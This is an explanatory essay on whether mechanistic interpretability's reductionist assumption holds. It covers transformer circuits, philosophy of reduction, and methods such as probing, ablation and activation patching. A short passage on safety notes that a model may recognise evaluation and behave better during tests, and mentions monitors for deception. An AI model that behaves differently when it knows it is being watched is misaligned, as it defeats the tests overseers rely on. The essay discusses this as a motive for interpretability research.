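# Reductionism in mechanistic interpretability

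## What mechanistic interpretability assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that produce its behaviour. The field exists because engineers write the procedure that trains a network, not the method the trained network uses. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody can read the method off those numbers at a glance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the result an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

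Mechanistic interpretability is reductionist in that researchers expect behaviours described in ordinary terms, such as recalling a capital city or deceiving a user, to be explained by particular mechanisms inside the network. This expectation might be right for some behaviours and wrong for others, and judging it requires some knowledge of how the network works internally.

### Inside a transformer

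Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each token. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

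Each layer contains two kinds of part. The first, attention heads, move information from one token's stream to another's. A head computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at each position so far, and copies information, called "values", from the positions where the match is strong. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own result to the stream.

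A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows the attention heads and works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The MLP's neurons are the units between the two matrices.

The weights are the numbers in all these matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the parts produce on a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

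Since every part adds to the stream, the stream after layer *L* is a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here *h*₀ is the embedding, *a*ₖ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer *k*, and *m*ₖ is the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. A sum is convenient to take apart because one can examine each term's contribution separately. But each layer computes its contribution from the earlier terms, so removing one term can alter all the later ones.

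In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) followed a short prompt through GPT-2 Medium, a small and now very old OpenAI model. The prompt asks for the capital of France, gives the answer Paris, then asks for the capital of Poland and ends before the answer. They applied the unembedding after every layer instead of only at the end, which shows the word the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

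Neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" appears in the first several layers. By layer 18, the favoured word at the final position is "Poland". Attention heads must have moved that information there, since no other component moves information between positions. The MLP in layer 19 then adds a single vector to the residual stream, which changes the favoured word to "Warsaw", and the remaining layers do not change it.

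Merullo and colleagues saved that vector and tested it on a meaningless prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China". When they substituted the vector for the output of the later MLPs, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. The vector seems to encode something like an instruction to replace any country with its capital.

The result is striking but rough. The substitution worked well only when Merullo and colleagues made it in layers 18 to 23 at once. Across the whole list of countries and territories, the correct capital became the model's first choice 21.3% of the time, and the vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases. At one point the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that it had never firmly learned many of the more obscure capitals.

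### Reverse engineering, features and circuits

Finding the Warsaw step is a small part of what researchers call reverse engineering. Programmers reverse engineer compiled software when they have only the binary file and want to recover something like the source code. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* draws the comparison in detail, matching the weights to the binary and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Olah takes the comparison seriously because nobody can try a model on every possible input, since the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. Code is a finite description that covers every input, and so are the weights.

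The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Actual results are more modest, and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes mechanistic explanations as often incomplete.

People were looking inside neural networks well before the field had a name. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspecting recurrent networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. The research programme in its present form dates from March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* on their study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They made three general claims: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form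 in different models and on different tasks, which they called universality.

A feature, on this account, is a property that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle. "Direction" has a geometric meaning. Picture the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space may run along a single axis, in which case one neuron carries the feature, or it may cut across many axes at once. Olah and colleagues needed the second option because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. (They suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap.)

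A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, together with the connections between them, that carries out a specific behaviour. A car detector in InceptionV1 takes input from features in the previous layer, and its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues set the weights for the curve detectors by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting version behaved much like the original.

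*Zoom In* calls its three claims "deliberately speculative" and prints them beside three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. It offers only anecdotal evidence for universality, one of its three claims, but says that circuits research could survive if that claim were false. The paper also expresses an early form of the reductionist hope that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits. The following year, Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers, beginning with toy models that had one or two layers and no MLPs. They had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

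Researchers have never quite agreed on how to define a feature. In the 2022 note, Olah pointed out that defining it as "a property people can articulate" excludes features that humans don't understand, while defining it as "any function of the input" admits arbitrary mixtures such as a car-and-cat detector. Barez and colleagues require that a structure's activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the model expresses that concept.

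Without the causal half, only a neural correlate remains, an internal state that reliably accompanies a behaviour whether or not it causes it. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers look for brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. A correlate is easy to mistake for a cause. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small recurrent network, with a 20-number internal state, that had learned a counting task. Two of its neurons closely tracked the running count. The experimenters copied the activity of both neurons from one run into another, which should have transferred the count if the network relied on them for it. Accuracy was 0.399, where 1 would mean that the network always behaved as the transplanted count required, and the errors followed no consistent pattern.

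### Four claims in one assumption

The reductionist assumption is that people can explain a network's high-level behaviours in terms of identifiable low-level parts. It combines four claims, some of which can be true when others are false. The first is decomposition, that a network divides into parts that people can study separately. The second is localisation, that a given behaviour depends on a small share of those parts. The third is legibility, that each part has a role a person can state briefly and correctly. The fourth is stability, that the match between parts and behaviour holds on new inputs, in new models and after further training.

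Nobody in the field has adopted these four assumptions as a set, and a researcher can accept some without the others, but parts of the list do appear in print. The first two names come from the philosophy of biology, where *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001) characterises reduction as decomposing a complex activity and localising its components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says the field's two key assumptions are that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes that algorithm. The first is close to legibility, and the second is localisation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise says the field's guiding belief is that networks can be described mechanistically in a way humans can understand. Universality, from *Zoom In*, covers only the part of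 stability that concerns new models.

Closing a quotation is a behaviour simple enough to test all four on. A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with almost all the weights forced to zero (in the sparsest models, about one in a thousand were nonzero), so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

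The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, to find the opening quote, and the second as its value, to copy the quote's type. The models still performed the tasks when Gao and colleagues kept only the circuits they had found and froze everything else at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they removed just the circuits.

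Here the four claims do rather well together. They need not have. Imagine a model whose neurons were all separable and easy to study one at a time, but which closed quotes by pooling tiny contributions from most of them. Decomposition would be true of it and localisation false. Ordinary networks lean some way in that direction: averaged over a set of simple tasks, Gao and colleagues needed circuits about 16 times larger in ordinary models of comparable quality. (That can still be a small share of the whole.)

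Localisation could also hold without legibility. Suppose the experiments had led to just two neurons, but one of them responded to opening quotes, French verbs and nineteenth-century dates. An engineer could disable string-closing by switching that neuron off and still have no short, true account of what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful roles. Researchers therefore look for better units, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which are second models that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In the weight-sparse models, legibility seems to extend beyond neurons to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) attaches short descriptions, such as "inside double-quoted span",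 to single weights feeding the quote-detecting neurons, and scores how well each description fits.

Legibility without stability is the most realistic case, because Gao and colleagues observed some of it. Their descriptions of the nodes were right for the test strings, but only some of the nodes kept exactly one meaning across the full range of training text. A different model might close strings by another method, and further training could change the method this one uses.

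Stability concerns the match between parts and behaviour, which can hold even when the behaviour is wrong. Another of their circuits estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. They predicted from this that long lists would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong. Long lists did cause this error in both the complete model and the isolated circuit, and similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

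By these measures, the Warsaw result is mixed. The vector's role is easy to state, but its location is imprecise because the substitution had to span several layers. Its stability is also uneven. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model, and Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital.

### Why safety research leans on the assumption

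Developers judge a model mostly by its outputs, which give limited information about how it works and what it can do. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers through different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails outside the test. A model may also recognise that it is being evaluated and behave better during the test. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

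These uses depend on the four claims to different degrees. A monitor that flags deception depends mainly on stability, because it could in principle use a mere correlate of deception, provided the correlate stays reliable on untested inputs. Predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation also requires a legible mechanism, as it did with the long lists. Ruling out a behaviour is the most demanding use, because the unwanted mechanism could be in a part of the network that the analysis left unexplained. Many studies rely on the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. Barez and colleagues call that assumption "largely untested".

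## What it means to reduce a behaviour to its parts

Philosophers argued for much of the 1970s and 1980s over whether classical genetics reduces to molecular biology, and the answer depended heavily on what "reduces" meant. *Reductionism in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) separates three theses. The ontological thesis is that a living thing consists only of molecules and their interactions. The epistemic thesis is that knowledge about higher-level processes reduces to knowledge about lower-level ones, for instance because facts about the parts explain the behaviour of the whole. The methodological thesis is that biologists do best to study the lowest level they can. None of these theses follows directly from another, though people often assume otherwise.

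Each has a counterpart for neural networks: that a network is nothing more than its weights and arithmetic, that facts about its parts explain its behaviour, and that researchers should study the parts first. The reductionist assumption falls under the second, explanatory thesis. Two simple machines illustrate the differences.

One example is a pocket calculator that stores numbers in binary, with a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. A small circuit called a full adder adds each column. It takes in two digits and the carry from the column to its right, and puts out one digit of the sum and a carry for the next column.

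The other is a tiny neural network that adds two digits, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 9. It has ten input units for the first digit and ten for the second, and one unit in each group is on. All of them feed a single hidden unit, *h*, through weights equal to the digits they stand for, so the unit for 3 contributes 3. Each possible answer *s*, from 0 to 18, then gets a score:

$$h = a + b, \qquad \text{score}(s) = 2sh - s^2 = h^2 - (h - s)^2$$

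The network gives the answer with the highest score. The last expression is largest when *s* equals *h*, so the network is always right. For 3 + 4, *h* is 7, the answer 7 scores 49, and its neighbours 6 and 8 score 48 each. (An engineer could set these weights by hand. Training seldom leaves anything so tidy.)

### Nothing over and above the weights

The ontological thesis is uncontroversial for both organisms and neural networks. Vitalists once opposed it in biology, believing that forces unknown to physics and chemistry govern living things. There is even less reason to doubt it for a network, because the output follows from the weights, the input and the arithmetic, and anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation.

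Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when they cannot differ without some difference at the lower level. Two copies of the adding network with the same weights cannot give different answers to 3 + 4. But the lower level can change without changing the higher level. If an engineer doubles the weights into *h* and halves the weights out of it, the hidden activation doubles and every answer stays the same.

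*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) accepts that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts, but calls networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism". Researchers know every weight and understand what each part computes, yet they do not understand the system. The paper compares these researchers to a physicist who can measure and move every atom.

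The comparison is a good reason not to infer the explanatory thesis from the ontological one, but it doesn't show that the explanatory thesis is false. Researchers understand the arithmetic of each part, and they may still discover what that arithmetic contributes to the behaviour. In the adding network, for example, they could know that a unit sums its weighted inputs before discovering that its role is to hold the running total.

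The ontological thesis also does not determine whether an investigation should start with the parts or the whole. Adding 1 to a long row of nines is a faster way to find out how many digits a calculator can hold than tracing its transistors. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued that biologists who use only reductionist strategies will systematically overlook some relevant features of organisms.

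People often call a property of the whole "emergent" when it is not apparent from the parts, but the word has two very different meanings. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their arrangement, though people may be able to discover it only by letting the system run. A strongly emergent property does not follow even in principle, so someone who knew every low-level fact and could calculate without limit still could not derive it. A network's outputs cannot be strongly emergent, since running the network derives them from the low-level facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write of emergent phenomena in networks, but they also hold that the low-level facts define a network entirely, which suggests they mean weak emergence.

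"More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, is the classic statement of why higher-level phenomena still matter. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that large collections of particles require new concepts at each scale. The carry in a calculator is a modest example, since the idea appears nowhere in semiconductor physics, yet an engineer would find the currents baffling without it. Neural networks fit Anderson's picture, except that reconstruction from the bottom up is easy. A computer does it every time a model answers a prompt, so researchers lack only the concepts to understand the result.

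### Nagel's bridge laws

Ernest Nagel gave the strictest well-known account of what a reduction has to achieve. In Nagel's 1961 model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* sets out, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other theory's laws. The two theories often have different vocabularies, so the derivation also needs bridge laws, which are statements connecting their terms. In the textbook version that *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* describes, each higher-level concept *F* needs a lower-level concept *P* that applies to exactly the same things:

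$$\forall x\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Px)$$

The calculator meets this standard. A four-digit binary register holds the number 5 if and only if its wires carry low, high, low and high voltages. Bridge laws like this one, together with the rules for a full adder, let us derive column by column that the machine will produce the sum. The derivation also corrects the law "it displays *a* + *b*", which is false for sums larger than the calculator's largest number. Kenneth Schaffner, who adapted Nagel's model for biology, allowed for such cases by requiring only that a corrected version of the higher-level theory follow from the lower-level one.

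The adding network also passes. Its running total is 7 if and only if *h* is 7, and we can prove from the scoring formula that it answers correctly for all 100 pairs of digits.

It is hard to see how a language model's behaviour could be reduced by strict deduction. Nobody has laws of how models recall capitals or deceive users that are precise enough to derive, or a description of the activations that occur in all cases of deception and no others. Critics of Nagel and Schaffner raised a similar objection in biology, that molecular biology does not consist of a small body of laws from which anyone could deduce classical genetics. A strict deduction must also state every condition that causally affects the result. For a gene, these conditions include other features of the organism and parts of its environment. For an attention head, they would include whatever else the model computes from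 the prompt that affects the output.

### The argument from multiple realisation

The most famous objection to this kind of reduction began as an argument about pain. In 1967 Hilary Putnam challenged the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument two premises and a conclusion, which in slightly different words are:

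1. Distinct physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Putnam supported the first premise by pointing out that animals with very different nervous systems, from people to octopuses, seem to feel pain. This premise is empirical, and it does not hold for every kind of thing. *Multiple Realizability*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, suggests that memory probably has multiple realisations and that water, which is always H₂O, does not. The second premise depends on what identity means. If pain were the firing of certain nerve fibres, a creature without those fibres could not be in pain.

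In 1974 Jerry Fodor used the argument to criticise bridge laws. Suppose that pain is one physical state in people, another in octopuses and so on. A bridge law for pain would have to say that a creature is in pain if and only if it is in one of a long list of physical states. Fodor thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a list would not match a natural kind in any physical science or appear in its laws. He accepted that each individual pain could be a physical event, but denied that the types of event in psychology match the types in physics.

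Addition readily illustrates Fodor's argument, since people have built adding machines from gears, relays and transistors. *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott, 2005) counts variation in both mechanism and materials as multiple realization. Two neural networks can run on the same chip, so the interesting variation between them is in mechanism.

Another adding network could work like a printed table, with 100 hidden units, one for each pair of digits. Each unit switches on only for its own pair and raises the score of the correct answer. This network gives the same answer as the running-total network on every input, but it has no running total. When the sum is 7, one of eight separate units is on, because eight pairs of digits add up to 7. A bridge law covering both networks would need the condition "*h* is 7, or one of these eight units is on", and it would need another clause for every new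 design.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who looks only at the physical details will miss real regularities. Suppose a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, takes out a phone and dials 9, then 1. Most people can predict that the next digit will be 1, because they know that people who see an accident call 911. A description of the pedestrian's neurons and muscles that doesn't mention emergencies leaves out this generalisation. Similarly, anyone who knows arithmetic can predict what both networks will answer to 3 + 4 without knowing which is which.

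Defenders of reduction have several replies. Robert Richardson pointed out that Nagel's derivations need only one-way links, from the lower-level state to the higher-level one, and multiple realisation does not threaten those. Others have been willing to identify the higher-level kind with the whole list. The main reply, which David Lewis made in 1969 and Jaegwon Kim developed later, is that reductions are local. Lewis compared the dispute to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" sound inconsistent until someone adds "this week" and "last week". In Kim's version, a bridge law applies only within one type of structure:

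$$S_i x \rightarrow (Mx \leftrightarrow P_i x)$$

If a system has structure *S*ᵢ, then it is in the higher-level state *M* exactly when it is in the lower-level state *P*ᵢ. For example, temperature in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid or a plasma it is something else, but scientists still regard temperature as a textbook case of reduction.

Kim's reply works for the two adding networks, each of which gets its own bridge law. It also suits interpretability, because researchers usually study one model at a time. If two networks add by different methods, the parts of each may still be separable, localised and legible. But they will be less stable, because an explanation of one network will not carry over to the other.

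Local reductions have a limit, however. Ned Block objected that if psychologists narrow their categories far enough to match particular physical states, they lose most of their generalisations. Terence Horgan went further, suggesting that even one person, at a single moment, might realise the same kind of mental state in radically different ways. A network could likewise use a lookup table for small sums and a running total for large ones. An explanation of either method would then cover only some of the inputs, and someone who had tested only small sums would not discover this. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks behave this way.

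### Three levels of description

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the input and output and what procedure it follows. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out that procedure. These levels offer a way to say where the two adding networks differ.

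At the computational level, the calculator does addition. At the algorithmic level, it adds binary digits from right to left, carrying as it goes, and at the implementation level it consists of transistors. The two networks have the same computational description, and they can share hardware and the basic operations of multiplying, adding and applying simple functions. They differ at the algorithmic level, where one keeps a total and the other looks up a pair.

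Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Marr's levels to identify the gap in current knowledge. Researchers know essentially everything, formally, about a network's implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications on chips. But they want explanations at the algorithmic and computational levels, detailed enough to be written as a program and run. Such an explanation must do more than match the network's outputs, because the table would give all the right outputs for the running-total network and be wrong about every step.

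Marr's levels are different descriptions of one machine, and they are easily confused with levels of parts and wholes. A full adder is part of a calculator, but addition describes what the calculator computes, so transistors are not parts of addition in the same sense.

The choice of level can matter a great deal. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, extend Marr's three levels to five and sort theories of consciousness by the level each one treats as critical. Their illustrative credences that current language models have the capacity for consciousness range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how much weight they give each level and how they read the evidence. They use this range to show how much the assumptions matter and warn against reading it as an empirical estimate.

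### Explaining by mechanism

Another group of philosophers, the new mechanists, started from how biologists explain things, which is seldom by deriving one theory from another. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described decomposition and localisation as the steps by which scientists find mechanisms. Later accounts add recomposition, in which scientists build a working model from what they have learned.

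*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this account to neural networks and distinguishes two ways of taking a system apart. Structural decomposition divides it into physical components, and functional decomposition divides it by the jobs those components do. In the calculator the two decompositions match, since each column of the sum has its own full adder. No part of the table network keeps a running total, so an investigator who reasonably guessed that function would have to revise the guess.

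The parts of a mechanism can also be mechanisms themselves. Logic gates explain how a full adder works, and transistors explain how each gate works. Rabiza notes that explanation stops at the parts a discipline regards as unproblematic, so an engineer can explain a calculator without going down to quantum physics.

Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. Interfering with the part should change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour should change the part. A calculator's battery meets only the first condition. Removing it stops the addition, but its voltage hardly depends on whether the calculator is adding 3 and 4 or 30 and 40. A light that flickers during each calculation meets only the second, because removing it doesn't change the sum.

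Changing the digits changes the hidden unit *h*, and forcing *h* from 7 to 9 changes the answer to 9. An extra unit that copied *h* but had no outgoing connections would also track the total perfectly, but it would only be a neural correlate because it couldn't affect the answer.

This is much less demanding than Nagel's model. A mechanist needs neither laws nor a complete theory at either level. The explanation can cover a single fact, leave some details for later and mention higher-level structures, such as the axon of a nerve cell. The mechanist can also hold the context fixed without describing it. If biologists disable a gene and an abnormality follows, they have learned something about the gene even if they know little about the rest of the cell. Merullo and colleagues likewise found the Warsaw step in GPT-2 Medium without a theory of how the model stores geography.

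The lighter standard doesn't require researchers to state the background conditions a mechanism depends on. A strict Nagelian derivation would, so it would show where the explanation stops applying. A mechanism that researchers establish against one background may not work the same way against another. Biologists have found that a single molecular pathway can have different effects in different cells. In a network, the background includes everything else the model is computing, and much of that changes with every prompt.

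Philosophers disagree about whether mechanistic explanation is a kind of reduction. Craver thinks it isn't, while Bechtel and Schaffner see room for a moderate reductionism. On Marie Kaiser's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's biology entry, an explanation is reductive only if it relies on lower-level features and internal parts, and those parts can be understood outside their original context. A full adder easily meets the last condition, since an engineer can test it on a workbench. The hidden unit is a harder case. Its arithmetic would be the same anywhere, but it represents a running total only because of the weights on either side of it.

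### Interpretability as a search for mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability fits this last account far better than Nagel's. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out their functional organisation (which components matter, what each does and how they work together). They contrast this with tools that explain one output at a time, for instance by highlighting the part of a picture that most influenced that output.

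One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it influenced the result, but not why the model relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

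Kästner and Crook want to understand the system as a whole, and they see no conflict between that aim and reductionist methods. They also deny that an explanation must cover every parameter. The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook answer the objection that biologists still do not understand the brain by saying that AI researchers have every connection weight and can perform any experiment they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recognize this complete access but stress how little understanding it has brought so far. Both points seem right, because access makes hypotheses much easier to test but researchers still have to think of them.

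Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network itself but not the tools, sampling method and automated prompts of the product around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces each step from cause to effect, and a falsifiable one could fail a test.

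"The network answers 7 because *h* is 7, and that gives 7 the highest score" qualifies as a reduction because it gives a cause inside the network. An experimenter could refute it by changing *h* and finding that the answer stayed the same. "The network answers 7 because its purpose is to add" is not a reduction, since it gives no such cause.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's causal condition requires a continuous chain with no unexplained gaps, whereas the new mechanists accept explanations that still lack some details. By the stricter standard, even the Warsaw result is only a partial explanation, because it leaves open how the MLP in layer 19 produces its vector. The condition makes more sense as a goal than as a test of which work belongs to the field.

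Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark on the pitfalls of reductionism but don't abandon the project, because they expect explanations to be in terms of features rather than single neurons or weights. Features are less obvious variables, which they expect researchers to discover much as physicists discovered subatomic particles. They think there are features to find because a network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible.

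Suppose the adding networks are trained on only 90 of the 100 pairs. A network that has learned the right weight for each digit will also get the other ten pairs right, while a lookup table will have no entries for them. Success on new pairs is therefore evidence that a network uses a compact method. It is weaker evidence that people can understand the method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat that claim as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

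They also acknowledge that good explanations of small parts may not combine to explain higher-level behaviour. Physicists do not know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics, and an account of features might similarly leave the larger questions about a model open. Even an explanation of the whole model may be insufficient when the behaviour comes from a larger system, such as several AI agents working together.

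*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* adopts Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up". Looking down means finding the components, looking around means working out how they are connected, and looking up means studying the behaviour and the setting in which it occurs. For the calculator, that means examining the adders, following the carry between them and pressing the keys to see what happens with very large numbers. For the adding network, it means examining *h*, the weights on either side of it and the answers to all 100 pairs. Responses to unusual inputs and patterns of error can suggest which mechanism to look for before anyone examines the parts.

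The paper also questions whether a network has one true decomposition. Mechanisms exist at several levels, and the best level depends on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. The paper concludes that researchers can dismiss the charge that their field is reductionist, since no level is more real than the others.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the field treats only the lowest level as important. The reductionist assumption remains, though, because a mechanism at any level needs parts that researchers can find and whose roles they can describe. Critics who consider networks too complex to explain from their parts doubt that such parts exist for the most important behaviours.

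## From correlation to cause to role

Only experiments can show whether such parts exist, and they produce three grades of evidence. The weakest is that researchers can read a property from a network's activations. The second is that changing the activations changes the network's behaviour. The strongest is that researchers know what operation the part performs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how both neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have been tempted to treat one grade of evidence as the next.

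In the adding network, an experimenter can read the running total from either the hidden unit *h* or its disconnected copy, *c*, so both meet the lowest standard, but only *h* meets the middle one. To show that *h* holds the total, and isn't just necessary for the network to work, the experimenter would have to set *h* to several values and get the matching answer each time.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents grammatical number. The researcher labels a few thousand sentences as singular or plural, runs the network on them, and saves the layer's activations. Most of these are for training the probe and the rest are for testing it. A typical probe computes

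$$P(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where *x* is the saved vector, training sets *w* and *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe is right about 95% of the test sentences, when guessing would get 50%, then grammatical number is decodable from that layer.

According to Barez and colleagues, probing between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations. Researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. But because the probe is not part of the network, its success doesn't show that any later layer uses the same property.

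Often no later layer uses the information that a probe finds. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. This shouldn't be very surprising in a transformer, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information about the input can remain there whether or not anything uses it.

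Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts reverse engineering, where researchers start with a network's parts and ask what each one does, with concept-based work such as probing, where they start with a concept and look for parts that match it. A researcher who trains a probe for "politeness" will get an accuracy figure even if the network has no single representation of politeness.

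### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have to interfere with a part of a network to find out whether the network uses it. The simplest way is ablation, removing or neutralising the part to see what changes. A common method is to set the part's activation to zero. If *h* is zero, the adding network's scores become −*s*², which is highest for 0, so the network outputs 0 for every question. Another method is to substitute the average activation. The average total over all 100 pairs of digits is 9, so the network outputs 9 for every question, which is correct for ten of the pairs. Both ablations show that *h* matters, but how much damage they do depends on the replacement value and the questions.

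Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a simple recipe:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

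If it does, the part helps determine which city the model names. In the adding network, copying *h* from a run on 5 + 4 into a run on 3 + 4 changes the answer from 7 to 9, while copying *c* changes nothing. The part can be anything from one neuron to a whole layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many of these choices as special cases of patching a subspace, a set of directions in activation space.

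Most effects on language models are matters of degree, so researchers measure how far a patch moves the probability of an answer. They often start by spoiling the input, then restore one part to the value it had on the intact input. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as a fraction:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{spoiled}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{spoiled}}}$$

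A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer. In one published example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. If restoring one part raised it to 0.5, the score would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54.

Restoring a part's normal activation shows whether that activation is enough to bring back some of the answer, while ablating the part shows how badly the network does without it. The two results can disagree, especially if several parts can do the same job.

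Steering adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour. A common choice is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of input, multiplied by a strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

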